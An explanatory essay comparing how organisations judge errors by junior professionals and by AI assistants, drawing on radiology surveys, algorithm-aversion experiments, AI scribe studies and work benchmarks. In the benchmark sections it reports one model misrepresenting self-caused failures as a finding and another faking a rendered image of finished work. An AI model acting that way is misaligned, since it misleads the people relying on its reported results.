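# Different error standards for human juniors and for AI assistants in professional work

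## What an error standard is, and how junior work is checked

In law, medicine, auditing and software engineering, senior people sign off on work that somebody else drafted. For most of these professions' history the drafter was a junior, meaning a trainee or recently qualified professional, such as a law firm associate or a resident doctor, whose work a more senior person reviews. Increasingly the drafter is an AI assistant, meaning an AI system that drafts, analyses or acts in work that a person then has to approve. An organisation's error standard is all the ways it treats mistakes from one kind of producer, and organisations may well have one standard for juniors and another for AI assistants without ever having decided to.

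A partner in a New York law firm wants to know whether a client can still sue over faulty machine parts delivered five years ago. She receives identical memos from an associate who joined in the autumn and from the firm's AI assistant. Both give the time limit as six years, which is New York's general period for contract claims, but the period for a sale of goods is four. A client who relied on either memo would pay to litigate a claim that expired a year ago.

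Whether the partner treats the two memos alike depends on what one means by a standard. The word covers four things.

One part of an error standard is the tolerated error rate, the share of wrong results that people say they would accept from a producer. The partner may expect a serious mistake in one of every ten memos from a first-year associate, yet consider software that makes half as many unfit for use. A second part is scrutiny, meaning how much of the work she checks and how carefully. She may look up every authority the associate cites and skim the AI memo because the prose is clean, or she may do the opposite. The third part is her reaction when she finds a mistake. She will probably have a short conversation with the associate and assign her another memo next week. She may never give the AI assistant another limitation question, or she may simply rerun the request and forget about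 the mistake. The last part is blame. If the memo reaches the client, the partner answers for it in both cases, since lawyers have a duty to supervise. Inside the firm, though, the associate can take part of the blame in her annual review. Software cannot, so the associate's share passes to the partner, to whoever bought the tool, or to nobody.

A firm can easily be stricter with an AI assistant than with a junior in how it responds to errors, yet looser in how it checks for them, or the reverse. For example, it might withdraw the assistant after a single wrong limitation period, which is harsher than anything it would do to an associate, even though nobody had checked the assistant's citations in the months before. Two honest observers could then disagree about whether the firm is hard or soft on AI.

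A hypothetical example shows why the distinction matters to clients. Suppose 10 of every 100 associate memos contain a serious error, and the partner, reading closely, finds 8 of them. Her catch rate, the share of errors present that she finds, is 80%, and two errors reach clients. Suppose the AI assistant makes only 4 such errors in 100 memos, but she reads those memos quickly and finds one. Three errors then reach clients, one more than with the associates, even though the AI assistant met the firm's demand for a lower error rate.

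Auditors already treat several of these components separately when they supervise people. *AS 1201* (2010), the supervision standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates US auditors, requires the partner in charge of an audit to see that someone reviews the team's work. How much supervision a person needs depends on the company's size and complexity, the assigned task, the risk of a material misstatement, and that person's knowledge, skill and ability. The partner remains responsible however much of the reviewing other team members do. When a second audit firm does part of the work, the lead auditor must also tell that firm in writing what the "tolerable misstatement" is, which is an amount of money rather than a judgment of anyone's skill. *AS 1201* has no rule on how to treat a team member who makes a mistake, so that is up to the firm.

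### Double standards and real differences

A double standard here means treating work differently because of who or what made it, when errors are equally likely, equally serious and equally easy to notice. If one producer makes mistakes more often, or makes mistakes that are more serious or harder for a reviewer to notice, treating its work differently is a response to the errors rather than to the producer's identity. Unearned leniency toward an AI assistant is as much a double standard as unearned suspicion.

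Organisations often treat human producers differently, usually without objection. At Google, a tech lead who owns a project and is certified by the company in its programming language can submit a change with one other engineer's approval. An intern submitting the same change needs approval from an owner with that certification. The company cannot know in advance that this intern's change is as good as the tech lead's, so it relies on how likely interns' changes are to have faults. The rule would become a double standard if interns' changes proved just as reliable, and their faults no more harmful or harder to spot, but the company kept it because they were interns.

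The frequency of errors alone is a poor guide to whether they are acceptable. *AI Mismatches* (Saxena, Jung and colleagues, 2025) offers a framework for judging AI projects before anyone builds them. It treats the frequency of errors, their severity, users' tolerance for them, and the ease of detecting and repairing them as separate factors. Frequent mild errors can be acceptable in a translation tool. Severe errors have to be rare, and when they are also hard to detect and repair, the project may not be feasible. The same error rate can also matter more in one task than in another. A voicemail transcript with a few wrong words is still useful, but a court transcript with as many may not be.

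Although the two memos are identical, the associate's error may be easier to notice, because an associate who is unsure about the limitation period might mention it in the corridor or hesitate when the partner asks. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), on the evaluation of legal AI, cites a representative of pro-bono organisations who complained that AI tools are "confidently wrong" and that people see them as more reliable. The paper proposes measuring how AI error differs from typical human error in the field, and how often each tool fails at each task. Until a firm has such figures for both its juniors and its tools, it can't say whether treating them differently is a double standard.

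The partner may also learn more about the next memo from an associate's mistake than from the same mistake by an AI assistant. If the associate confused the general contract period with the one for goods, the partner can guess what else the associate is likely to get wrong, because she was once a first-year herself and has supervised many. She has much less basis for guessing where the AI assistant will fail next, so she might reasonably read its next memo more closely.

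The phrase "double standard" entered this debate through an argument about explanations. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), Zerilli, Knott, Maclaurin and Gavaghan worried that people hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard of transparency, possibly because they overestimate how transparent human decision-makers are. The philosopher Scott Hill disagrees in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*. He accepts for the sake of argument that people are just as opaque as AI systems, but replies that the hidden processes in people are more stable, more uniform and safer. He then imagines humans who are as varied and change as fast as AI systems, with hidden processes as indifferent to human concerns as those of AI may be, and concludes that nobody should entrust decisions to them either. In his view, the stricter demand comes from the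 risk, not from the fact that the AI isn't human.

Hill's thought experiment can also be applied to errors. Suppose an associate made mistakes as often as the AI assistant, and they were just as serious and just as well hidden in fluent prose. The partner has a double standard if she would treat this associate more gently or more harshly than she treats the software. The test doesn't show whether that double standard is justified.

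### How professions handle junior error

A senior usually reviews all of a junior's work at first, uses the corrections to teach, and gives the junior more autonomy as they build a track record.

Software has an unusually well-documented example at Google. *Knowledge Sharing* recounts that in the company's early days its third employee, Craig Silverstein, sat down with every new hire and went through their first major piece of code line by line, down to the whitespace. Google later turned this habit into the "readability" programme, in which a central group of volunteer reviewers comments on an engineer's changes in a given programming language. Google asks the reviewers to treat this as mentoring and to cite the guideline behind a comment, so that the engineer learns the reason for it. Reviewers comment less as the engineer absorbs the guidelines, and eventually the engineer graduates. Graduates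 may vouch for the readability of their own code and review other people's, but another engineer still has to approve their changes.

In surgery, how seniors react to a trainee's mistake depends on the kind of mistake. The sociologist Charles Bosk spent 18 months in the 1970s among the surgical residents at the University of Chicago and, according to the Association for Academic Surgery, sorted surgical errors into four categories. Technical errors are failures of skill, and judgmental errors are wrong choices about treatment. Normative errors, such as hiding a complication from the senior surgeon, breach the duties of the role. Quasi-normative errors break the personal rules of one particular senior. The title of Bosk's study, *Forgive and Remember*, fits the way seniors treat honest slips, which they expect from a trainee but expect not to see again, though they make no such allowance for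 dishonesty.

These categories fit AI assistants poorly. A junior who invented a court decision would have committed a normative error and might lose the job. AI tools also cite cases that do not exist, but it makes little sense to call that a lapse of character. A partner could dismiss a false citation as a technical error, or she could react as she would to a dishonest associate and never use the tool again. In either case, she would still not know how often the tool will repeat the error.

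The three steps are also something of an ideal. According to Bloomberg Government's *Legal Mentorship Was Already Broken. AI Just Made It Obvious*, juniors in law firms learned largely by opening an old document, saving it under a new name and revising it, and feedback depended on who had time. Comparing AI assistants with juniors who receive patient, line-by-line correction may therefore overstate how much correction juniors get.

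AI companies themselves compare their products to new staff. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, its developer guide to Claude, tells users to think of the model as "a brilliant but new employee" who lacks context on how the organisation works. OpenAI (2026) goes further in announcing Frontier, a platform for running what it calls AI coworkers. It says it started from how companies already bring on people: onboarding, learning through feedback, access to the right systems, and clear boundaries. On this view, a firm can copy all three steps for AI assistants.

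A partner can review an AI memo as closely as any other, but correcting an AI seems more like amending the office manual than training a person. When the partner explains the four-year rule to an associate, the associate applies it to every later memo, for every partner, and may work out that other kinds of contract have special periods too. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, each session starts fresh. Corrections carry over as notes, either in instruction files that people write or in a memory that the tool saves for itself. The software loads these notes as context, but the model may not follow them, and Anthropic advises a separate enforcement mechanism for anything that must happen every time. The automatic notes stay on one machine, while a shared instruction file can reach a whole team's sessions at once, which training one associate cannot do. OpenAI claims that its AI coworkers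 improve with feedback, but this is a vendor's description of its product, and a firm that wants to rely on it would have to measure whether corrections last.

The practice of giving juniors more autonomy as they build a record applies only partly to AI assistants. An associate next year will be the same person with more experience, and medical trainees likewise remain the same people as they move through formal levels of autonomy. Next year's AI assistant, however, may run on a different model. Anthropic's prompting guide covers sixteen current models and, where a technique names one of them, warns users to test it again before applying it to another. A record of good memos from one model calls for the same caution.

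Teaching also gives the partner a reason to spend more time on the associate's memo than on the AI assistant's, even if both make errors equally often and their errors are equally serious and equally easy to spot. Reviewing the associate's memo corrects it and also makes the associate a slightly better lawyer. The partner's extra scrutiny is a double standard by the strict definition, but the term describes a pattern of treatment and does not imply that the treatment is wrong.

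### Who the human is

Researchers can test the case of the two memos with a label experiment, in which people judge identical work attributed to different authors. Few of these experiments compare AI with a junior. Most compare it with an expert, a colleague, or "a human" who is not described further.

The choice of which human to compare the AI with can reverse a finding. Suppose a partner would accept serious errors in 2% of a senior colleague's memos, 5% of an AI assistant's and 10% of a recent hire's. A researcher will report that this same partner is lenient towards AI if the comparison is with the senior colleague, and strict if it is with the recent hire.

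Research on trust in algorithms has already met this problem. Some experiments find algorithm aversion, where people rely less on an algorithm than on a person even though the algorithm is at least as accurate. Others find algorithm appreciation, where people give advice more weight when they think it comes from an algorithm. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) cites earlier research that traces part of this conflict to how experimenters describe the human and the algorithm, because the descriptions change how competent each seems. *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024) relays a classification in which the factors behind aversion include the human's expertise and social distance from the person deciding. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) summarises experiments by Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore that compared the algorithm sometimes with an outside adviser and sometimes with the participant's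 own estimate.

To interpret a result in this field, readers therefore first need to know which human the AI was compared with. A finding that people punish AI more harshly than they punish an expert doesn't show how they would treat a trainee, whose mistakes they expect and whose work they already planned to check. A finding about "a human" is even harder to apply, because each participant imagines a different person.

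Juniors' work is also getting harder to separate from that of AI assistants, because juniors use the assistants themselves. Thomson Reuters, which sells legal research tools, expects junior lawyers to learn their trade by building and supervising the systems that write first drafts. Others doubt this. Runyon (2026), in *The professional judgment gap*, reports AI researcher Hidenori Tanaka's concern that companies are automating the grunt work that teaches judgment through struggle and feedback, and asks what happens when people delegate judgment before they have developed it.

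Suppose the associate had the AI assistant draft the limitation memo, read it through, missed the mistake and put her own name on it. The wrong limitation period is both the AI's error and the associate's failure to catch it. The partner cannot tell from the memo whether to teach the associate the law on limitation or how to check an AI's draft. The partner uses the associate's record to decide how closely to check her work, but some of that record may reflect the tool's work. She also no longer sees the clumsy paragraphs that used to show where a first-year was struggling. If the associate never mentioned the AI assistant, the partner is unknowingly applying her standard for juniors to AI work.

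## Error rates that people tolerate, and error rates that are measured

A researcher can easily ask people what error rate they would accept from a person and from a machine, then compare the answers. To judge whether those answers are reasonable, someone also has to measure how often each makes errors. This is harder, because the measured rate depends heavily on what the person counting treats as an error.

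### The Copenhagen survey

The radiology department at Bispebjerg-Frederiksberg Hospital in Copenhagen spent almost a year preparing to use an AI system that diagnoses osteoarthritis from knee X-rays. The system then misread the first patient's X-ray, for no obvious reason. In *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?*, Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues (2023) recall being surprised by how sceptical they became after this one mistake. Misreading a knee X-ray is not life-threatening, and a correct reading can spare the patient an unnecessary scan or keyhole operation. The team had to decide how often the system was allowed to be wrong.

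At a morning conference in February 2022, the department's staff used a polling app to answer how often radiologists and reporting radiographers (radiographers who also interpret images) may make mistakes when reporting on knee osteoarthritis, and how often AI models may. On average, the 44 people in the final analysis accepted errors in 11.3% of cases from human readers and 6.8% from AI, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.002).

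An earlier validation study compared the same AI system and human readers with expert readings. The system was wrong 13% of the time, and the human readers were wrong 10–14% of the time. The staff's figure for humans is within that measured range, while their figure for AI is about half the system's measured rate. Taken literally, the two averages would rule out the system and leave many of the human readers in their jobs, although they perform about equally well. A department has to have human readers but can choose not to install an algorithm, so staff may have named a human rate close to what they were used to.

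The survey is weak evidence for any more general claim. Everyone answered the question about humans first, and anyone who thinks a machine should improve on people would then naturally name a lower error rate for AI. The respondents included secretaries and administrative staff, and the poll did not record their roles, so nobody can separate out the radiologists' answers. All the respondents came from one department, which had trained its whole staff in AI.

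The result also depends on leaving one person out. Forty-five people answered both questions, and the researchers excluded one as an outlier. That person would have accepted error rates of 30% from humans and 80% from AI. Including them raises the averages to about 11.7% for humans and 8.4% for AI, and shrinks the gap from 4.5 points to about 3.3. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that the smaller gap would narrowly miss the usual threshold for statistical significance. The other 44 people's answers about AI also varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 8.8 points, which is more than their average.

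Even if the gap is real, it may not be a double standard. The system's maker intended it to assist a clinician, but the department was using it to sort patients without immediate supervision, and a specialist read the images only later. Staff who knew this may have wanted fewer mistakes from a system whose output nobody checked straight away. Some may also have heard about the first patient, and seeing an algorithm make a mistake can reduce people's trust in it. The humans in the question were qualified staff, so the survey doesn't show what the department would accept from a trainee.

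Lenskjold and colleagues suspect that mistrust explains much of the gap. Human colleagues have built up goodwill, they write, which leaves AI as "the asocial guy in the room." They also point out that approved medical AI is usually locked, so it gives the same answer for the same X-ray on day 100 as on day one, and the people working with it can't expect it to improve. They answer the question in their title with "Not necessarily", provided the AI keeps to a reasonable standard and helps departments that are short of staff.

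### Which specialist AI has to match

For *A survey of clinicians on the use of artificial intelligence*, Scheetz, Rothschild and colleagues (2021) asked 632 eye doctors, radiologists, radiation oncologists and dermatologists in Australia and New Zealand in 2019 how well AI tools must perform compared with specialists. Of the respondents, 64.1% wanted tools that screen people for disease to perform better than the average specialist, and 80.1% wanted the same of tools that help a specialist reach a diagnosis.

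The more recent *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology* (Partridge, Janda and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 122 Australian dermatologists and trainees in April and May 2024. For diagnostic support, 52% wanted an error rate at least as low as the best dermatologist's, including 22% who wanted it lower still. Another 18% would accept AI that beats the average. For melanoma screening by health workers without specialist training, a smaller share, 38%, wanted the AI to match or beat the best dermatologist. The share who wanted AI to at least beat the average was lower than in the 2019 survey, but that survey covered a different mix of specialties, so the difference is weak evidence of a trend.

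About half the respondents set a standard for AI that they would probably fail themselves, because almost no dermatologist is as good as the best one. Hospitals don't expect trainees to match their best consultant before giving an opinion on a mole. But neither survey asked what error rate the doctors would accept from a human assistant, so neither measured a double standard directly.

Doctors are stricter about diagnostic support than about screening, even though in diagnostic support a specialist makes the final decision and might catch a mistake. They may have been thinking about usefulness rather than danger. A dermatologist gains little from a second opinion that is worse than her own, whereas a nurse in a town without a dermatologist could gain a lot from an average tool. If so, part of the high standard for AI comes from what the doctors would use it for.

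These answers also come from people with little experience of the tools. In the dermatology survey, 57% had never used AI for clinical work, and 41% said they couldn't judge how accurately AI diagnoses skin cancer. Only 16% of those invited replied.

### Reasons, and choices between error rates

Interviews explain better than polls why people might set different limits. For *Women’s perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography* (2024), Viberg Johansson, Dembrower and colleagues interviewed 16 women at a Stockholm hospital in early 2023, while it was running a trial of AI in breast cancer screening. The women were much more willing to accept a missed cancer from a radiologist than from the AI. They considered human error understandable, but most expected healthcare technology to make no errors and asked why a hospital would introduce it otherwise. One said "it should be a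 hundred percent". A few disagreed, pointing out that neither people nor statistical software can be right every time.

Two of the women gave a different reason. They worried that a mistake by the AI would be systematic and therefore catastrophic, whereas one radiologist who misses a few cancers in a day does limited damage. This is a better argument for a stricter limit than the belief that machines should be perfect. Suppose a hospital has ten radiologists, each with a different blind spot, and an AI system that makes as many errors overall but always misses the same kind of tumour. Most of the radiologists would catch that tumour, but the AI working alone would miss it in every patient, and having the same software read the image again would not help.

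The hospital was using the AI alongside radiologists. In its trial of 55,581 women, one radiologist plus the AI detected more cancers than two radiologists and called back fewer women for further tests. Although the interviewees would not tolerate AI errors, many said they would accept AI if it found more cancers, and all of them accepted it as long as one radiologist stayed involved.

The strongest evidence that patients don't simply prefer humans to read their scans comes from a study in which they had to trade one feature against another. Clinton, Foss and Bloomfield (2026), in *The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions*, recruited readers of a newsletter for people with macular disease, an eye condition that can require repeated injections. The 181 who finished the task ranked 13 scenarios for reading their retinal scans. The scenarios differed in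 whether a human or an AI read the scan first, whether the error rate was 5%, 10% or 20%, how quickly the result came, and whether a human, an AI or nobody checked it. The researchers used the rankings to calculate how much each feature influenced people's choices.

The error rate accounted for 34.4% of the total influence, having a second reader for 33.6%, and speed for 21.1%. Whether the first reader was human or AI accounted for 10.9%, but this probably overstates how much the patients cared as a group, because those who preferred a human and those who preferred AI roughly cancelled each other out. The average scores for a human and an AI first reader were almost equal (0.012 and −0.012). The patients liked having an AI second reader (0.744) nearly as much as a human one (0.901), and both scored far above having no second reader (−1.65).

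Adding these scores gives about −0.03 for a scan with a 20% error rate and a human check, and about −0.79 for a scan with a 5% error rate and no check. On average, then, the patients preferred the checked scan, even though its first reading had four times as many errors. That preference makes sense only if the checker finds more than 15 of the 20 errors in every 100 readings, since the unchecked scan would have only 5. The study didn't tell the patients how many errors the checker would find.

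The macular patients and the Copenhagen staff answered different questions, which may partly explain why they seem to disagree. The Copenhagen staff said how many errors they would allow. The macular patients knew the error rate of every option, so they did not have to guess whether the AI was worse. If much of the mistrust of AI comes from a suspicion that it makes more mistakes than anyone admits, stating the rate should reduce that mistrust. The samples also differ. The patients were probably unusually willing to consider AI, because they had volunteered for an online survey and about half of those who started it did not finish the ranking. Some commented that the ranking was too difficult, and others wrote that only humans should make decisions about humans.

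How much accuracy people want from an AI tool also depends on where they use it. Besanson and Todeschini (2026), in *Accuracy Standards for AI at Work vs. Personal Life*, analysed answers that 170 people gave in September 2024. Accuracy was "extremely important" to 24.1% for AI tools at work and to 8.8% for AI tools in private life. With "very important" included, the figures were 67.0% and 32.9%. Respondents rated the importance of accuracy, so the results don't give a tolerated error rate, and each respondent decided what "accurate" meant. But the gap is a reason not to assume that someone who tolerates a chatbot's wrong restaurant tip will be as tolerant of a wrong limitation period at work.

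### What counts as an error

All of these surveys treat an error rate as a fact to look up. This is nearly true for a knee X-ray, because the reader chooses from a short list of diagnoses. Even then, experts sometimes disagree about the same image, and doctors still debate the diagnostic criteria. Most professional drafts are much longer than a diagnosis and can go wrong in many more ways.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, tested three commercial AI scribes, which listen to a conversation between doctor and patient and draft the clinical note. They ran 142 consultations through the scribes and collected 565 notes. Some of the mistakes were serious. One note replaced the ibuprofen that a patient took for cramps with nifedipine, a blood pressure drug that nobody had mentioned. Two of the scribes wrote up physical examinations for telephone consultations.

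To count such mistakes, the researchers had an AI model search every note twelve times, mostly for one known type of error at a time. Filtering out the less important suggestions left 5,898 possible errors. Two AI models from different companies then checked each one against the transcript, with instructions to reject it if they could find any defensible reason to, and a third model settled disagreements. This left 618 errors, in 31.3% of the notes.

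They then repeated the check on 115 of the notes, changing only the instructions to the model. They had first told it to reject whatever it could. This time they told it to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the patient's record, even if it was minor or arguable.

| Who checked, and how | Possible errors confirmed | Notes with at least one error |
|---|---|---|
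| Claude Opus 5, told to reject where defensible | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, told to reject where defensible | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both, with a third model settling disagreements | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, told to keep what a reviewer would want corrected | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The same notes therefore look mostly acceptable or almost all faulty depending on one instruction. That instruction affected some kinds of error much more than others. For text under the wrong heading, the original check confirmed 4.3% of the possible errors and the looser one confirmed 88.5%. A misplaced paragraph is easy to excuse, but a careful doctor would still move it. The original check confirmed possible dose errors far more often than most other kinds, since a model can compare two numbers with little room for interpretation.

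Fox and colleagues say that neither 27.8% nor 96.5% is the true rate. There is some evidence that doctors count errors more like the looser check does. Two clinicians separately reviewed a total of 13 possible errors that the models had rated important and then rejected. The clinicians didn't know about the rejections, and they judged all 13 errors to be genuine. However, they agreed with nearly everything they were shown, so they may just have been inclined to accept flagged errors.

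The same problem arises when a law firm compares its associates with its AI assistant. A partner teaching an associate marks everything she wants changed, including clumsy headings and missing caveats. If she checks the AI memo only for wrong law, the associate will appear to make far more mistakes, even if the memos are equally good. If she instead excuses minor flaws in the associate's memo as normal for a first-year but marks the same flaws in the AI memo, the AI will appear worse. In both cases, her double standard is built into the figures she would use to justify treating the two differently.

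Counting errors in human work by the same rule guards against this. Fox and colleagues cite a study by Palm and colleagues (2025), employees of a company that sells AI scribes, who looked for invented content in notes on the same consultations. They found some in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the physicians' notes. A hospital that saw only the first figure might abandon the product. The AI notes were worse by 11 percentage points, but most of the problem would probably remain if physicians went back to writing their own notes, unless the researchers defined invention very broadly.

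A single rate also doesn't show what kinds of errors it includes. The women in Stockholm said they would rather have more false alarms than a missed cancer, so they would prefer a system that mostly raised false alarms to one with the same total error rate that mostly missed tumours. None of the surveys of acceptable error rates separated false alarms from misses.

### AI work against a staff or client standard

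Another way to measure AI is to ask whether its work would be acceptable from a person paid to do the job. *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), published by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, describes one such test. In February 2026 an Epoch AI researcher tried to hand over three of his own tasks to AI, judging each by whether he would use the result. AI failed all three. For one of them, writing a newsletter article, he gave the model two rounds of feedback with about forty comments, roughly what a junior would get. The model fixed some problems and introduced others, and he concluded that he would rather rewrite the article from scratch.

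Epoch then turned this into a regular test. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that the October round gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) defines the score as the percentage of the requirements for a human employee's work that the model's output meets. A score of 100% means that Epoch could safely hand the task over. The top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

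The November round again tested six models, including the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six met the employee standard, not even the two that rank highest on Epoch's own index of AI capabilities.

Epoch's result is less damning than it sounds. Epoch drops tasks that AI can already do, so by design the test contains work that AI still gets wrong. For example, it removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Hong and her co-authors also call a 65% score a failure because Epoch would reject or revise such work from a human. That is a fair standard for an employee working alone, but senior people routinely revise juniors' drafts. To find out whether AI meets the standard for a junior, Epoch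 would have to measure how long a senior colleague needs to fix each AI draft and compare that with the time needed to fix a new hire's.

The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of work, with 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. Three evaluators judge each project and the majority decides. When the benchmark launched in October 2025, the best AI agent passed 2.5% of the projects. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports pass rates of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, dates these results to July 2026, before Fable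 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra came out, and gives 16.1% for Fable 5.

The AI's 15.8% score doesn't imply that humans would score 100%. Each human deliverable in the benchmark is finished work that met a professional standard, and the organisers had already filtered 550 projects down to 240, partly for quality. Projects that a freelancer botched or abandoned were therefore excluded. Nobody gave the same briefs to a second group of freelancers and had the same evaluators judge their work blind. Such a group would surely fail on some projects, and a group of recent graduates would fail on more. The index therefore measures how often AI equals successful professional work, which is useful for a client choosing whom to hire, but it doesn't show how the AI's failure rate compares with a person's.

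The index provides a second example of how much the reviewer matters. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge to replace the human evaluators and adjusted it until it agreed with them on older models. On newer models, it passed far more projects than humans did: 17.9% versus 6.25% for GPT-5.5, and 18.8% versus 8.33% for Opus 4.8. Part of the reason is that a proper check requires opening the files in professional software, which current agents do badly. On an architecture project, GPT-5.5 produced a crude 3D model and used an image generator to fake a picture of the finished room that would have impressed anyone who looked at nothing else.

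### Juniors and AI assistants on the same tasks

None of this research properly compares juniors with AI assistants. Epoch used its employees' standard, the Remote Labor Index used experienced freelancers, and the dermatologists named the best or average specialist. The knee X-ray study measured people and AI on the same task, but Lenskjold and colleagues do not say how senior the human readers were. Fox and colleagues cite a larger comparison by Reddy and colleagues (2026), in which thirty raters scored notes on five standard cases from eleven AI scribes and eighteen human note-takers. The raters did not know who had written each note, and they scored the AI notes lower on every aspect of quality. This is a good design for comparing juniors with AI, but the raters scored quality and did not verify individual errors, so the study gives no error rates.

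A law firm could run its own comparison by giving the same research questions to first-year associates and to the AI assistant, removing the names and any telltale formatting, and having partners mark all the memos against one written definition of a serious error. But if associates really make a serious error in 10% of memos and the assistant in 4%, the firm would need about 280 memos from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. Few firms could spare partners to mark 560 memos, and the supplier might well have replaced the model by the time they finished.

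## Reliance after a mistake: algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Few firms have error rates for their own juniors and tools, so a partner's trust in either depends largely on the mistakes she happens to notice. Psychologists have studied how people react to such mistakes, mostly using forecasts and estimates whose accuracy can be checked. Their two best-known findings, algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation, mostly describe different situations, though the names sound like opposites.

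### Watching a model make mistakes

The term algorithm aversion comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). In the first of its five studies, 361 people played a university admissions officer. They read application data for real MBA students, such as test scores and work experience, and forecast each student's performance as a percentile among classmates. A statistical model also forecast these percentiles from the same data.

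One group of participants first made 15 practice forecasts and saw how far off they were. A second group saw the model's 15 forecasts and their errors, a third did both, and a fourth skipped the practice. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for all of the next ten students. Each forecast within 5 percentiles of the student's actual result earned them a dollar.

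The model was not very accurate, but it was more accurate than the participants. Among those who saw both its forecasts and their own, the average error was 23 percentiles for the model and 27 for the participants. Yet people who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to bet on it than people who had not, even if they had seen it outperform them. Seeing their own errors did not significantly reduce people's willingness to bet on themselves.

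The pattern also appeared when the model's advantage was much larger. In a study of 1,036 people who ranked US states by airline passengers, participants were off by about 8 ranks and the model by about 4, yet seeing the model perform made people less likely to choose it. An earlier version with 410 people gave weaker evidence, and the drop was not statistically significant among those who had seen the model do better.

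In four of the five studies, people compared the model with themselves, not with another person as a supervisor would. The fifth, with 354 people, comes closer because the human forecaster was a stranger who had taken part in the first study. Participants rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Those who saw only the stranger's forecasts had 0.32 points less confidence in the stranger than people who had seen no forecasts, and those who saw only the model's had 0.44 points less confidence in the model. These drops were much closer together than in the first study, where confidence was 0.23 points lower for oneself and 0.55 for the model. Some of the tolerance for human error was therefore probably tolerance for one's own errors. But when participants saw the stranger's and the model's forecasts side by side, confidence was 0.43 points lower in the model and only 0.14 lower in the stranger, so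 tolerance for one's own errors cannot be the whole explanation.

### Advice labelled as algorithmic

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, ran label experiments on advice. Participants made an estimate, received advice and could then revise their estimate, and the researchers measured how far they moved towards the advice. For example, someone who guesses that a man in a photograph weighs 143 pounds, is advised that he weighs 163 and settles on 153 has moved halfway, giving the advice a weight of 50%.

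All 202 participants in the first experiment received the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound off the true figure. They weighted it at 45% on average when it was labeled as coming from an algorithm and 30% when it was labeled as coming from other people. The averages were 37% and 21% for forecasts of songs' chart positions, and 38% and 26% for guesses about whether one person would find another attractive. Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers to predict the result of the attraction experiment. On average, the researchers expected people to prefer the human advice.

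People can show algorithm appreciation and still give an algorithm's advice too little weight. In a further experiment, the human advice came from one randomly chosen person, and the algorithm's advice drew on the estimates of 314 people. To be as accurate as possible, participants should have moved their own estimates halfway towards the person's and all the way to the algorithm's. They moved 24% of the way towards the person's and 34% of the way towards the algorithm's, so they underused the algorithm's advice more than the person's.

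Logg and colleagues compared 301 members of the public with 70 US national security professionals, most of whom worked for the government or its contractors. Both groups estimated the weight of the person in the photograph and made three forecasts, including whether Britain would formally start leaving the EU before July 2017. The public again gave more weight to advice labelled as algorithmic than to advice labelled as human, but the professionals gave little weight to either. The two groups' forecasts were about equally accurate when the advice was labelled as human, but the professionals' forecasts were less accurate than the public's when it was labelled as algorithmic.

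This is the closest either study comes to the partner's situation, but it is weak evidence. The professionals distrusted advice from people as well as from the algorithm, which may be a habit of people who forecast for a living. Ignoring the advice was also not always a mistake. It gave a 12% chance that a Western government would impose sanctions over a cyberattack by the end of 2016, and one did so on 29 December.

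### Why both results can be true

People in the advice experiments had not seen the algorithm make a mistake. Logg and colleagues point out that in the admissions and airline studies, people who had not seen the model's errors either preferred it to the human or were indifferent. The aversion appeared after people saw the model perform. A law firm might therefore be enthusiastic about a tool in the first month and reject it after it first gets a limitation period wrong.

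People's willingness to rely on an algorithm also depends on whose judgment it would replace. Logg and colleagues reused the airline task with 403 people, none of whom saw any past forecasts. When the alternative was another participant, 88% bet on the algorithm, compared with 66% when the alternative was themselves. People had about the same confidence in the algorithm in both cases, but more confidence in themselves than in a stranger. This suggests that a partner will find it easier to let an AI assistant replace an associate's first draft than to let it overrule her own view of the law. However, the stranger in these experiments was not a trained associate and had no track record with the person choosing.

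The two sets of experiments also measured reliance differently. Dietvorst and his co-authors made people hand over all the remaining forecasts or none of them, while the other experiments measured how far people moved towards a piece of advice. The second measure is closer to what a partner does with a draft, since she can keep the analysis and correct the time limit. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), a follow-up by Dietvorst and the same co-authors, found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. If this carries over to professional drafts, the all-or-nothing experiments overstate how often a reviewer would abandon an AI assistant after a mistake, because a reviewer can always edit.

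### The 2025 meta-analyses

A meta-analysis pools the results of many studies. Because studies use different scales, researchers convert the results to Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. In the two meta-analyses below, a negative d means that people favoured the human. A d of −0.21 is small. If answers follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating of a human would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of an AI about 56% of the time.

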